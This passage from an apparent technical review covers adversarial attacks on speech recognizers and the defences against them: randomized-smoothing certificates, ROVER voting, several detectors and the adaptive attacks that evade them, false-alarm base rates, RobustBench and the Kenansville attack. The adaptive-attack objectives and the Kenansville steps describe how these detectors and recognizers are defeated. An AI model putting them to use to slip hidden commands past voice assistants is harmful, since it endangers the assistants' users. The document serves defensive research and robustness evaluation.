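The certified limit is tiny for a recording. Noise of standard deviation σ on the 80,000 samples of a five-second sentence has a norm of about $\sigma\sqrt{80{,}000}$, or 283σ, which is 221 times the limit. The largest perturbation the guarantee covers is therefore about 47 decibels below the noise the defender adds.

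Olivier and Raj added noise at an SNR of roughly 10 to 14 decibels in the milder of their two settings. With 90% agreement, a certificate for a five-second sentence would cover only perturbations with an SNR above about 57 to 61 decibels. The Carlini-Wagner attack on their undefended recognizer produced perturbations at 27 decibels, more than thirty times as strong. More agreement doesn't help much. Even if the recognizer gave the same answer for all of 100,000 noisy copies, the defender could be 99.9% confident only of a limit of around 3.8σ, which is 37 decibels below the noise.

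Speech is at a disadvantage here because recognizers tolerate less noise than image classifiers do. At the milder setting, Olivier and Raj's noise raised the WER of DeepSpeech 2 from 9.7% to 27%, and that of a Transformer from 5.7% to 12%. Twice the noise raised them to 63% and 35%. The length of a recording isn't a disadvantage, since the gap at 90% agreement would be 52 decibels for the 268,203 values in one of Carlini and Wagner's photographs.

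(Olivier and Raj give σ as 0.01 and 0.02 in their tables but as 0.1 and 0.2 in one passage. The smaller values are probably correct, because noise at 0.1 pushed error rates to at least 70% in the vocoder experiments of the same year.)

### Voting on words instead of sentences

Choosing the most common answer works for images because thousands of noisy copies share a short list of labels, but transcripts of noisy speech rarely repeat. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of one recording typically produced 100 different transcripts, even with a fairly stable recognizer. Each word has a small chance of error, so few copies of a whole sentence are transcribed perfectly, and the faulty transcripts differ from one another. The defender would need thousands of runs to estimate reliably which transcript is most likely.

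They used ROVER instead, a program from the 1990s for combining the outputs of several recognizers. It works in two steps:

1. Align the transcripts word by word, using the time at which each word occurs. A missing word counts as a silent entry.
2. At each position, choose the word that occurs most often.

Suppose a recogniser transcribes three noisy copies of "lock the front door" as "lock the fund door", "look the front door" and "lock a front door". Taking the most common word at each position recovers the correct sentence, even though all three transcripts are wrong and a vote on whole sentences would end in a three-way tie.

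Without retraining, a sentence vote over 100 noisy copies left the WER of DeepSpeech 2 at 27% under the milder noise, the same as a single noisy run. ROVER lowered it to 20% with only 16 copies. Retraining on noisy speech helped more, and combining it with ROVER brought the WER to 9% under the milder noise and 12% under the stronger noise, compared with 9.7% for the undefended recognizer on clean audio. The combined defence loses little or no accuracy on ordinary speech, but the defender must transcribe every recording 16 times.

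Olivier and Raj tested the defence against adaptive attacks that averaged the gradient over 16 noisy copies. The table gives the WER, which they capped at 100%, for 100 recordings under untargeted PGD with 50 steps.

| SNR of at least | Undefended | MP3 compression | Noisy training, milder noise, ROVER | Noisy training, stronger noise, ROVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8% | 9% | 9% | 14% |
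| 35 dB | 63% | 59% | 31% | 34% |
| 30 dB | 89% | 71% | 43% | 46% |
| 25 dB | 100% | 79% | 59% | 60% |
| 20 dB | 100% | 100% | 81% | 77% |
| 15 dB | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's claim of success against all attacks with inaudible noise is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The attack still garbled more than 40% of the words at 30 decibels, which Olivier and Raj themselves later treated as roughly imperceptible. The claim fits the results for the targeted attack better. To force a chosen sentence, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an SNR of 14 decibels against the milder noise and 8 against the stronger, compared with 27 for the undefended recognizer. At 8 decibels, the perturbation is about nine times as strong as the one needed against the undefended recognizer, and anyone would hear it.

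The vote adds little protection. With the stronger noise and no vote, the WER at 30 decibels was also 46%. Voting made the stronger noise practical by improving accuracy on ordinary speech, where the WER in this test fell from 19% to 14%. Olivier and Raj don't describe any attempt to optimize an attack against the vote, which an attacker could try next.

### What the guarantee covers for speech

These results are measurements, and a better attack could overturn them. Olivier and Raj also proved a guarantee for sentences, using a yes-or-no question in place of a label. They fix a reference sentence $s$ and a tolerance $k$, and ask whether the transcript of a noisy copy has a WER below $k$ when compared with $s$. There are now only two answers, so the image certificate applies. If the answer is yes with probability $p$ above one half, then it remains yes with probability above one half for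 any perturbation with

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(1-p)\big) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For example, if 90% of the noisy transcripts have a WER below 20% against $s$, more than half still will after any perturbation with a norm below 1.28σ.

This promises less than a user might expect:

- The reference $s$ is the recognizer's own transcript. If the recognizer misheard the original recording, the guarantee protects the mistake.
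- Any words within the tolerance may change. With a tolerance of 30%, an attacker could still turn "lock the front door" into "unlock the front door".
- The result concerns individual noisy runs. More than half of them stay close to $s$, but the transcript that ROVER assembles from all of them could still be further away.
- The limit applies to the norm of the change in the waveform. A small shift in time, playback in a room, or a new waveform from a vocoder can easily exceed it without sounding very different.

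The 2021 study did not compute a certificate, because estimating $p$ precisely enough takes tens of thousands of runs per sentence, which was too slow on the graphics card used. Ten thousand noisy copies of a five-second sentence amount to about 14 hours of audio, so a fast modern recognizer could probably process enough copies to estimate $p$ for a small test set. The certificate would still cover only perturbations far below the level attackers use.

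### How robust the defences are, compared with images

No known defence keeps speech recognition transcripts usable against a white-box attacker who adds barely audible noise and will accept any wrong text. In *TransferBreaker*'s white-box test, the best recognizers still got more than half the words wrong. But noise and retraining forced the Carlini-Wagner attack to become plainly audible before it could produce a chosen sentence, so these defences are useful against hidden commands to voice assistants. They do much less for a transcription service whose users want their own speech transcribed wrongly.

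Image classifiers don't have a complete defence either, and making them robust also lowers their accuracy on unaltered pictures. *TransferBreaker* cites an accuracy of about 88% for the best ordinary model on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. The best robust model labels 77% of unaltered pictures correctly and 57.7% of attacked ones.

That 42% error rate for images is not directly comparable with the 54% to 62% for speech, because the image figure counts whole images and the speech figure counts single words. If 57% of words are wrong and errors are independent, a ten-word sentence has about one chance in 5,000 of being completely right. Scored on whole sentences, even an adversarially trained recognizer would therefore have close to zero accuracy under white-box attack. It still gets a little under half of the words right, but a reader cannot tell which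 ones.

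## Detecting adversarial audio, and attackers who know the detector

A detector scores each recording for how suspicious it is, without trying to recover the correct transcript. The operator rejects recordings that score above some threshold or asks the speaker to repeat them. The recognizer doesn't change, so the detector affects ordinary users only when it raises a false alarm.

Researchers usually measure detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of ordinary recordings wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random adversarial recording gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is convenient because researchers can calculate it without choosing a threshold, but anyone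 who runs a detector has to choose one.

### What gives an adversarial recording away

When a speech recognizer hears only the first half of an ordinary sentence, it usually transcribes that half much the same way as when it hears the whole sentence. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) found in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* that adversarial examples often lack this consistency. Their detector transcribes an opening segment of the audio and computes the word error rate (WER) between that transcript and an equally long piece from the start of the full transcript.

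In one example, DeepSpeech transcribed a recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and its first half as "then good bye said the raps". After an attack, it transcribed the full recording as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but the first half as "he goes cancer". The attacker had optimized the perturbation for the complete recording. DeepSpeech also processes audio in both directions, so removing the second half affects how it processes the first.

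With the cut at the halfway point, the AUROC was 0.94 on Common Voice and 0.93 on LibriSpeech. A small network that Yang and colleagues trained to tell adversarial from ordinary recordings reached only 0.71 and 0.65.

The method has two weaknesses. Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, point out that a harmful attack may need to change only one word, such as "doctor" to "doorman" in a request to call someone. The WER between the two transcripts would then be low, and if the changed word comes last, the opening segment doesn't contain it. The method also has trouble with very short commands, because half of a one-word recording doesn't contain a complete word.

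Noise flooding relies on neural networks tolerating random noise better on ordinary inputs than on adversarial ones, a difference researchers first exploited for images. In *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018) added random noise to a recording and raised its level step by step until the output changed. A change at a low noise level suggests that the recording is adversarial. They also confined the noise to different frequency bands and trained a classifier on the resulting five scores.

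The classifier caught 93.5% of Alzantot and colleagues' adversarial commands, and 91.8% of the clips it flagged were adversarial. Since the test had 900 ordinary clips and 856 adversarial ones, it must have wrongly flagged about 8% of the ordinary clips.

The recognizer in that test could only choose among ten words. Full transcripts are harder to handle, since a little noise may also change a letter in the transcript of an ordinary recording. The method still has some value for sentences, with an average AUROC of 0.90 against the Carlini-Wagner attack in a later comparison on seven recognizers.

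That comparison comes from Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, which introduced a detector based on the recognizer's own uncertainty. At each step $t$, the recognizer gives a probability $p^{(t)}(i)$ to every possible token $i$ (a character or word piece). The entropy of these probabilities is

$$H(p^{(t)}) = -\sum_i p^{(t)}(i)\,\log p^{(t)}(i).$$

An attack normally stops once the recognizer outputs the target text, so it can leave a lot of probability on other tokens, which raises the entropy. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 1.28, although the first token is the most likely in both cases. DistriBlock averages the entropy over the recording, fits a normal distribution to the averages from ordinary speech, and flags recordings whose averages fall too far out in that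 distribution.

The researchers tried six features, including entropy. The median token probability did slightly better than entropy, and they say they don't yet understand why. The median's average AUROC against the Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.99, compared with 0.95 for temporal dependency, but it fell to 0.97 when the ordinary recordings contained background noise, which also makes a recognizer less certain.

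Untargeted attacks were harder to detect. The AUROC averaged 0.87 for PGD, 0.90 for the Kenansville attack and 0.60 for Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, which changed relatively few words. The researchers set each threshold to catch at least half of the attacks and, where possible, to flag no more than 1% of ordinary recordings. The thresholds met both goals for targeted attacks, and the reported accuracy implies that the detector caught about 84% of them. For the three untargeted attacks, catching at least half meant flagging an average of 49% of ordinary recordings, which is too many for practical use.

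Akinwande and colleagues look for unusual activity inside the network instead. The best DeepSpeech layer gave an AUROC of 0.97 on one collection and 0.98 on another, but a different layer gave 0.04, which means the adversarial recordings almost always looked more normal than the ordinary ones. A defender would therefore need to know in advance which layer to trust. On Lingvo, against Qin and colleagues' masked attack, the best of four layers reached 0.76.

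### Running one model at three precisions

Computers store numbers with limited precision. The standard 32-bit format for neural networks, FP32, represents values between 0.5 and 1 in steps of about 0.00000006. The 16-bit format FP16 has steps of about 0.0005 in that range. BF16, another 16-bit format, covers a much wider range of magnitudes, but its steps between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004. Many current models can run in any of the three.

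In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (March 2026, revised July), Pizarro, Narasimhan and Fischer use these small rounding differences against attackers. They expected the transcript of an adversarial example made at one precision to change at another, while ordinary speech would give nearly the same transcript at all three.

They tested this on 18 models. Twelve were for English: a wav2vec 2.0 encoder with CTC, a recurrent encoder-decoder, a Transformer and Whisper, each trained separately at the three precisions. The other six were German versions of the CTC and recurrent models. For each model, they made 100 adversarial examples with the Carlini-Wagner attack, each with a different target text. They also tested the English models on 100 examples from a masked attack.

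As a defence, the method picks a precision at random for each recording. The table shows how often the Carlini-Wagner examples still produced the exact target on four English models trained and attacked at FP32.

| Model | Run at FP32 | Run at FP16 | Run at BF16 | Random precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 100% | 72% | 17% | 61% |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder | 100% | 52% | 23% | 59% |
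| Transformer | 100% | 65% | 43% | 69% |
| Whisper | 100% | 28% | 39% | 56% |

The rounding effect is surprisingly large for a defence that needs no retraining, but it is weak on its own because most of these attacks work on the first try. If each of the three precisions is equally likely, an example that works at one of them will succeed at least a third of the time, so an attacker who can replay a command needs only a few attempts.

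The researchers scored the transcripts only against the attacker's target text. A transcript that doesn't match that text may still be wrong, so the results don't show how much of the original speech the defence recovers. PVP Vote, one of the defences that Liao and colleagues compared, appears to be a version of this method, and it left Whisper with high error rates under untargeted attacks.

Changing the precision barely affected recognition of ordinary speech for eleven of the twelve English models. The exception was the recurrent model trained at FP16, whose WER on clean recordings rose from 2.9% to 5.8% at BF16 and to 3.8% with random precision. The paper calls the differences negligible across all architectures, which isn't true of that model.

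To detect attacks, the method transcribes each recording at all $K$ precisions and averages the WER over every pair of transcripts:

$$D(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{WER}\big(f_{p_i}(x),\, f_{p_j}(x)\big).$$

Suppose the model outputs "open the door" at two precisions and "open a door" at the third. The word error rates for the three pairs are 0, 1/3 and 1/3, so their mean, $D$, is 22%. For ordinary speech, the average $D$ was below 1% on the three models for which the researchers report it. The detector flags recordings with a much higher $D$ as attacks.

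The next table gives the AUROC on English recordings for both attacks together. Each range covers the three models of one architecture.

| Architecture | PVP | Noise flooding | Temporal dependency | DistriBlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 0.91–0.95 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.99 |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder | 0.91–0.98 | 0.70–0.73 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Transformer | 0.75–0.78 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.97 |
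| Whisper | 0.77–0.86 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.94–0.99 |

DistriBlock ranked first alone on eight of the twelve models, and the new detector did so on one. The new detector did worst on the Transformer and Whisper, which matter most for current systems. On the Transformer, the masked examples often still worked after a change of precision, and the detector's AUROC on those examples alone was only about 0.64.

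One practical advantage is that it needs only the finished transcripts, while DistriBlock needs the probabilities of all tokens. It was also faster, taking 0.08 seconds per recording compared with 7.36 for noise flooding. And it works on one- and two-word recordings, which the researchers had to leave out when they tested temporal dependency.

### Attacks designed to pass the detector

All the figures so far were measured against attackers who did nothing to avoid detection. Image researchers already knew that such figures can be poor evidence of a detector's security, because in 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors for adversarial images.

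Yang and colleagues tried to defeat temporal dependency themselves. They first perturbed only the opening segment, which produced the target in 2% of cases. Then they attacked the two parts separately and joined them, but the joined recording gave a different text. A third attack did better. It required the full recording to give the target $t$ and the opening segment to give the start of the target:

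$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x+\delta,\,t) + \ell((x+\delta)_k,\,t_k)\big),$$

where $k$ marks the cut. If the attacker and the detector both cut at the halfway point, the AUROC fell to 0.61. If the detector cut at two thirds instead, it was 0.96, and with a random cut it was 0.89. An attacker who prepared for three different cuts lowered that last figure to 0.79, while one who also used random cuts left it at about 0.87.

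Yang and colleagues conclude that a random cut makes the detector robust. Their results show that the attack fails when the attacker guesses the wrong cut, but 0.79 is already a considerable drop. According to the 2023 DistriBlock paper, Zhang and colleagues later evaded the detector by preserving the correlations over time that it relies on.

DistriBlock also fails against an attacker who accounts for it. In 2023, Pizarro and colleagues took finished adversarial examples and optimized them further, adding a penalty for the distance between each recording's score and the average score of ordinary speech. After 1,000 more steps, nearly all the examples still produced their target transcriptions, and the average accuracy of the various DistriBlock classifiers fell to between 45% and 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

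The perturbations had become much louder, so the researchers added a second check that removes noise with two filters and compares the transcripts from before and after filtering. It separated the loud examples from clean speech with an average accuracy of 88% to 97%, depending on the version.

DistriBlock argues that an attacker must either remain detectable or become noisy enough for filters to catch. Its supplementary results include cases in between. With a different schedule for the penalty, the AUROC on an English recurrent model fell to 0.53 at a segmental SNR of 9.5 decibels, compared with 14.9 decibels for the original attack. On a German wav2vec 2.0 model, it fell to 0.67 at 12.2 decibels, but on an English Transformer it remained at 0.98. The filters were tested on the louder examples, against an attacker who didn't know about them. Smoothing and similar cleaning steps have done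 badly once the attacker includes them in the optimization, so the filters need an adaptive test too.

For the precision-based detector, an adaptive attack is straightforward. The word error rate between transcripts has no useful gradient, but the attacker can avoid it by demanding the target at every precision:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert\delta\rVert + c \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\,\ell(f_p(x+\delta),\, t).$$

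This works like optimizing over many simulated rooms, but with only three cases to cover. When it succeeds, the three transcripts match, so nothing looks suspicious.

In the July revision, Pizarro and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on the three German CTC models, using 100 recordings and 1,000 steps per recording. They also attacked DistriBlock and two combined detectors, Hybrid JS and Hybrid MP, which use features from both methods. Every attack produced its exact target. The ranges below cover the three models.

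| Detector | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, adaptive attack | Segmental SNR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17.4 to 18.8 dB |
| DistriBlock | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 14.5 to 15.3 dB |
| Hybrid JS | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.64 | 8.4 to 10.1 dB |
| Hybrid MP | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −0.5 to 3.6 dB |

The ordinary attack had a segmental SNR of 19 to 20 decibels on these models. Evading the precision-based detector therefore took only 1 to 2.4 decibels of extra noise, and evading DistriBlock took about 5 decibels. The attacker had to add far more noise against the combined detectors, but neither of them reliably detected the resulting audio.

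DistriBlock's AUROC of 0.70 offers little protection in practice. If the scores of ordinary and adversarial recordings followed normal distributions of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 6% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The paper also says that "all existing defense frameworks" share this vulnerability equally. But the experiment covers only four detectors, two of them combinations of the others, on three versions of one German recognizer. It includes no adaptive attacks on noise flooding, temporal dependency or Whisper. Even the detectors in the table were not equally vulnerable, since DistriBlock could still separate the recordings to some extent and the precision-based detector could not separate them at all.

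It is still reasonable to suspect that detectors will fail against attackers who know how they work. Rajaratnam and Kalita warned that adaptive attacks might defeat their noise flooding detector. Akinwande and colleagues wrote down the objective for an attack on their own detector and argued that the attack would be very slow, but didn't run it. Until the detectors are tested against adaptive attacks, there is no good reason to expect either to withstand one.

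### Whether forcing audible noise is enough

Pizarro and colleagues reply in both papers that evading the detector leaves the attacker with audible noise. Abdullah and colleagues had listed added distortion in 2020 as one of the burdens that a good defence should place on attackers. Distortion matters to someone trying to get past telephone surveillance, for example, because the person at the other end still needs to understand the call.

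At a segmental SNR of −0.5 decibels, the perturbation is about as strong as the speech in an average segment, so a listener would almost certainly notice it. This helps the defender when somebody is listening and can act, such as when a strange noise comes from the television and the voice assistant answers. It helps little if the assistant is in an empty room or a server transcribes an audio file that nobody plays.

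The argument also depends on which detector the attacker faces. Only the combined detectors forced the attacker to add much more noise. Evading the precision-based detector alone required an extra 1 to 2.4 decibels, which would be hard to notice unless the original perturbation was already close to audible.

Even against the combined detectors, an attacker may need less noise than this attack used. The attack ran for 1,000 steps, whereas the ordinary examples for the English models took 4,000. A longer or better-designed search could find quieter examples, and one that also used hearing thresholds could hide more of the noise under the speech. The attack added about 6.5 to 9 decibels more noise against Hybrid MP than against Hybrid JS, although Hybrid MP was the weaker detector against ordinary attacks. Its features may be harder to satisfy with little noise, or this attack may have been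 badly suited to them, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Some attacks don't work by adding noise. The vocoder attack by Liao and colleagues garbled Whisper's transcripts but left the speech easy for people to understand, and the same examples also worked against other sizes of Whisper and against HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 models with CTC. A detector that looks for added noise may have much less evidence to use against untargeted attacks like this one.

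### False alarms when attacks are rare

Detectors face a further difficulty that better features alone may not solve. Suppose a voice service receives one attack per 100,000 utterances (an invented figure, but attacks on ordinary users are surely rare), and its detector catches 99% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In ten million utterances, there are 100 attacks. The detector catches 99 of them and also flags 99,999 ordinary utterances. The share of alarms that are real is

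$$\frac{99}{99 + 99{,}999} \approx 0.1\%.$$

So about one alarm in a thousand is real. This example also assumes a better detector than DistriBlock, which caught about 84% of targeted attacks at roughly that false-alarm rate, even though those attackers weren't trying to avoid it.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000. None of the studies above could measure a rate that low. With 100 ordinary recordings, as in the DistriBlock tests and the German experiment, one false alarm is a rate of 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, a researcher would need to test about 300,000 ordinary recordings and get no false alarms. A company with a large voice service could run such a test, and ordinary recordings are much easier to collect than adversarial ones are to compute.

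The harm from false alarms depends on how the service responds to them. At a 1% false alarm rate, someone who gives 20 commands a day would have one wrongly rejected about every five days. Asking the person to confirm the command instead would be only a minor nuisance. The operator could also run the detector only when the transcript contains a risky request, such as unlocking a door. If such requests make up 1% of all commands and every attack aims at one of them, there is one attack per 1,000 checked utterances, and about 9% of alarms are real. Attacks that only garble ordinary dictation would then go unchecked.

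### Telling a person from a loudspeaker

A voice assistant can also use liveness detection, which tries to distinguish a human speaker from a loudspeaker. This would stop replayed commands whether or not they contain a perturbation. Liveness detection doesn't depend on how the attacker computed the audio, so an attacker can't avoid it merely by making the recognizer's outputs agree at three precisions or lowering their entropy.

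Distance is a major limitation. Abdullah and colleagues describe one detector that worked at up to 6 centimetres and another that worked at up to 5 metres, while two other studies didn't give a distance. They put the average American room at 11 by 16 feet, so an attacker's loudspeaker could be nearly 6 metres from the device, slightly beyond the range of even the better detector. Several of these methods also use machine learning, which an attacker could try to fool, and some need sensors besides the microphone. The 5-metre method needs neither machine learning nor extra sensors and, according to the survey, withstood an adaptive attacker.

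These figures describe the field in 2020. Liveness detection also applies only where speech should never come from a loudspeaker. It can't protect a service that transcribes uploaded files, podcasts or video calls, since that audio reaches the recognizer as a recording or through someone else's equipment.

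## Comparing results without a shared benchmark

In 2026, Liao and colleagues, Prescott and colleagues, and *TransferBreaker* all tested defences for versions of Whisper against PGD. They didn't all use the same languages or the same kind of limit on the perturbation, so their results don't show which defence works best. Ranking the defences would require running them all again. Image researchers can often look up how defences compare, because they have had a public leaderboard with standard attacks since 2020.

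### RobustBench and AutoAttack

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard for image classifiers because many published defences looked stronger than they were. It ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can compute this share exactly for a large network. Testing with an attack gives only an upper limit, because a better attack may find harmful perturbations that the first one missed. A researcher who tests a defence with a weak attack will therefore report too high a number.

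RobustBench fixes what the attacker knows and may do. The attacker has white-box access and can change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10, or 4 out of 255 on ImageNet. A separate CIFAR-10 ranking limits the overall size of the perturbation instead. Every classifier then faces AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in order:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary training loss.
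2. The same attack with a loss based on the gaps between class scores, which still works if the defender rescales the scores.
3. A targeted attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only observes the classifier's output.

Each attack runs only on the pictures for which the earlier ones failed to fool the classifier, so a picture counts as robust only if all four fail. None of the attacks needs tuning, so researchers aren't tempted to tune them badly. The project's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, gives an example with 50 pictures and only the first two attacks. The classifier labelled 46 unaltered pictures correctly. The first attack fooled it on 19 of these and the second on one more, which left 26 of the 50, or 52%. An ordinary PGD attack had left 58%.

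Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that have useful gradients, give the same answer every time, and don't solve an optimization problem while classifying. They argue that defences which break these rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder to run. The rules would exclude much of the work on speech, though adversarial training would qualify. Neural codecs round their values and so have zero gradients almost everywhere, while randomized smoothing and random numerical precision give varying answers. Prescott and colleagues found that codecs looked very robust until they attacked them with a better approximation of the gradient, which suggests that the caution is justified.

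Even AutoAttack can overestimate a defence's robustness. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.5%. More than ten points of that drop came from Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. This is suspicious because an attacker with gradients should do at least as well as one without. With 30 restarts instead of one, Square Attack lowered the accuracy to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved.

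To enter the leaderboard, researchers must have a public paper and share their model's parameters so that the organizers can repeat the test. Anyone may submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the leaderboard shows each model's lowest accuracy under any attack so far. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outsiders to submit attacks, and too few did.

The standard test quickly exposed weak defences. A late 2020 leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* lists four defences with robust accuracy below 1.5%, although all four classifiers labelled at least 89% of unaltered pictures correctly. It lists the network by Mądry and colleagues at 44.0%, close to the 45.8% they had measured with twenty steps of PGD. In the September 2025 copy of the documentation, the best model reaches 73.7%. The limit and the pictures stayed the same, so the rise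 from 44.0% is good evidence of progress.

Researchers still use the benchmark, but its CIFAR-10 rankings have stopped changing much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust models across four rankings, and no CIFAR-10 entry was newer than 2024. As of September 2025, the project's code had last changed in March, according to Ecosyste.ms. AutoAttack has lasted better, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls it the standard tool. Bunzel ranks a different model first, at 75.3%. The documentation lists that model at 73.1%, probably because it gives the lowest figure from any attack, while Bunzel used AutoAttack's.

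Bunzel's main complaint is that the leaderboard doesn't show how accurate each model would have been without the defence. On images that hadn't been attacked, robust models were less accurate than the same or a similar network trained normally, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### Which recognizers are hardest to attack

For speech, Olivier and Raj came closest to this kind of comparison in 2022 by running the same attacks on seven recognizers. The first two result columns below, which include the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), show results for the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack. The last column shows results for an untargeted version of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, which uses no gradients, at an average SNR of 20 decibels.

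| Recognizer | Exact target reached | SNR | Rise in word error rate, genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent encoder-decoder | 66% | 14 dB | 20 points |
| Recurrent CTC | 91% | 23 dB | 18 points |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 100% | 37 dB | 17 points |
| Transformer CTC | 100% | 40 dB | 15 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 100% | 35 dB | 7 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 100% | 35 dB | 13 points |
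| wav2vec 2.0 large | 100% | 32 dB | 8 points |

The Transformers were clearly the easier targets for the Carlini-Wagner attack. It worked on the Transformer encoder-decoder with a perturbation about one fourteenth as strong, relative to the speech, as the one that often failed on the recurrent encoder-decoder. But under untargeted PGD, Transformers made fewer errors than recurrent models, and the genetic attack also did more damage to the recurrent models. Whether the move to Transformers looked safer therefore depended on which attack a researcher ran.

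Olivier and Raj couldn't explain the reversal. The two attacks have different goals, and PGD ran for 100 steps while Carlini-Wagner ran for 5,000. Much of the Transformers' apparent resistance to PGD could come from the shorter search. A perturbation that makes a recognizer write the attacker's sentence also makes it get nearly every original word wrong, so it would succeed as an untargeted attack too. The Carlini-Wagner results therefore prove that, at an average of 37 to 40 decibels, some perturbations completely ruin the Transformers' transcripts. If PGD used a louder perturbation and still left many words intact, it failed to find one that works. AutoAttack avoids this mistake for images by running several attacks on each picture and counting the best result.

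With both methods, encoder-decoders were harder to attack than CTC models. Olivier and Raj suspect that this, too, is partly because the search is difficult, as gradients become less useful in deeper networks.

### What a hundred recordings can show

Olivier and Raj ran the costly attacks on only 100 recordings. If an attack succeeds on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ recordings, an approximate 95% interval for its true success rate is

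$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

The interval is 56% to 75% for 66 successes in 100, 84% to 95% for 91, and 96% to 100% for all 100. These intervals don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the order of the recognizers in the Carlini-Wagner test.

Small samples would miss smaller differences. Suppose a new defence lowered the success rate from 66% to 60%. A researcher would need about 1,000 recordings for each version of the recognizer to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, or somewhat fewer if both versions were tested on the same recordings. In 2018 the Carlini-Wagner attack took about an hour per recording. At that speed, one graphics card would need more than nine months to attack 1,000 recordings on all seven recognizers. Newer cards are faster, but the time required explains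 why speech researchers settle for small samples. An example evaluation in RobustBench's documentation uses 5,000 ImageNet pictures, which would narrow the confidence interval around 66% to about 65% to 67%.

A short test can be misleading. In the documentation's small example, the classifier's robust accuracy was 52% on 50 pictures with two attacks. The same classifier scores 59.5% in the full evaluation, which uses all four attacks. Adding attacks can only lower the score on a given set of pictures, so the 50 pictures must have been unusually hard.

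The interval also accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of recordings. Each of the 100 attacks in Olivier and Raj's test aimed at one of three sentences, so the results provide little evidence of how success would vary with other targets. Uncertainty in word error rates (WERs) is easy to underestimate too. Errors tend to cluster within a transcript, so 100 transcripts of 20 words provide much less evidence than 2,000 independent words would.

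### The Kenansville attack

In at least one case, two teams tested the same attack and got results that nobody can reconcile. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, designed the attack for people who want to keep their phone calls out of automatic surveillance. They named it after a recognizer's mistake, which turned "No Evil" into "Kenansville", a town in Florida. Their idea was that recognizers rely on faint parts of speech that people don't need. The attack works as follows:

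1. Split the recording into its frequency components with a Fourier transform.
2. Remove every component weaker than some threshold and rebuild the audio from the rest.
3. Submit the result to the recognizer. If the transcript is still right, raise the threshold, and if it is wrong, lower the threshold to restore some quality.

A binary search finds a suitable threshold in at most 15 queries. A second version splits the recording with singular spectrum analysis, which derives the components from the recording itself instead of using fixed frequencies. Neither version lets the attacker choose the transcript.

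The team tested recordings of the 1,000 most common English words on five recognizers, two of them from Google. The attack eventually made each recognizer get at least 85% of the words wrong, with audio that the team judged comprehensible. In a separate study, 61 people transcribed a one-minute phone recording that had been altered in parts, and the alterations made no statistically significant difference. The attack also worked after the audio had travelled over a mobile network. Yang and colleagues' temporal dependency detector detected it no better than guessing would.

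Three years later, Olivier and Raj found that the Fourier version had little effect on LibriSpeech sentences unless the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 20 decibels, low enough for people to easily hear the change.

They give two reasons why the results are hard to compare. First, the 2019 team measured distortion as the mean squared error between the original and altered samples, and treated the average error of GSM, an old mobile-phone codec, as the limit of comprehension. Second, the original recordings behind the published 2019 examples were of lower quality than LibriSpeech's, so the attack may work best on speech that recognizers already find difficult.

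The two measures can be related if the scale of the samples is known:

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\text{mean of } x^2}{\text{mean squared error}}.$$

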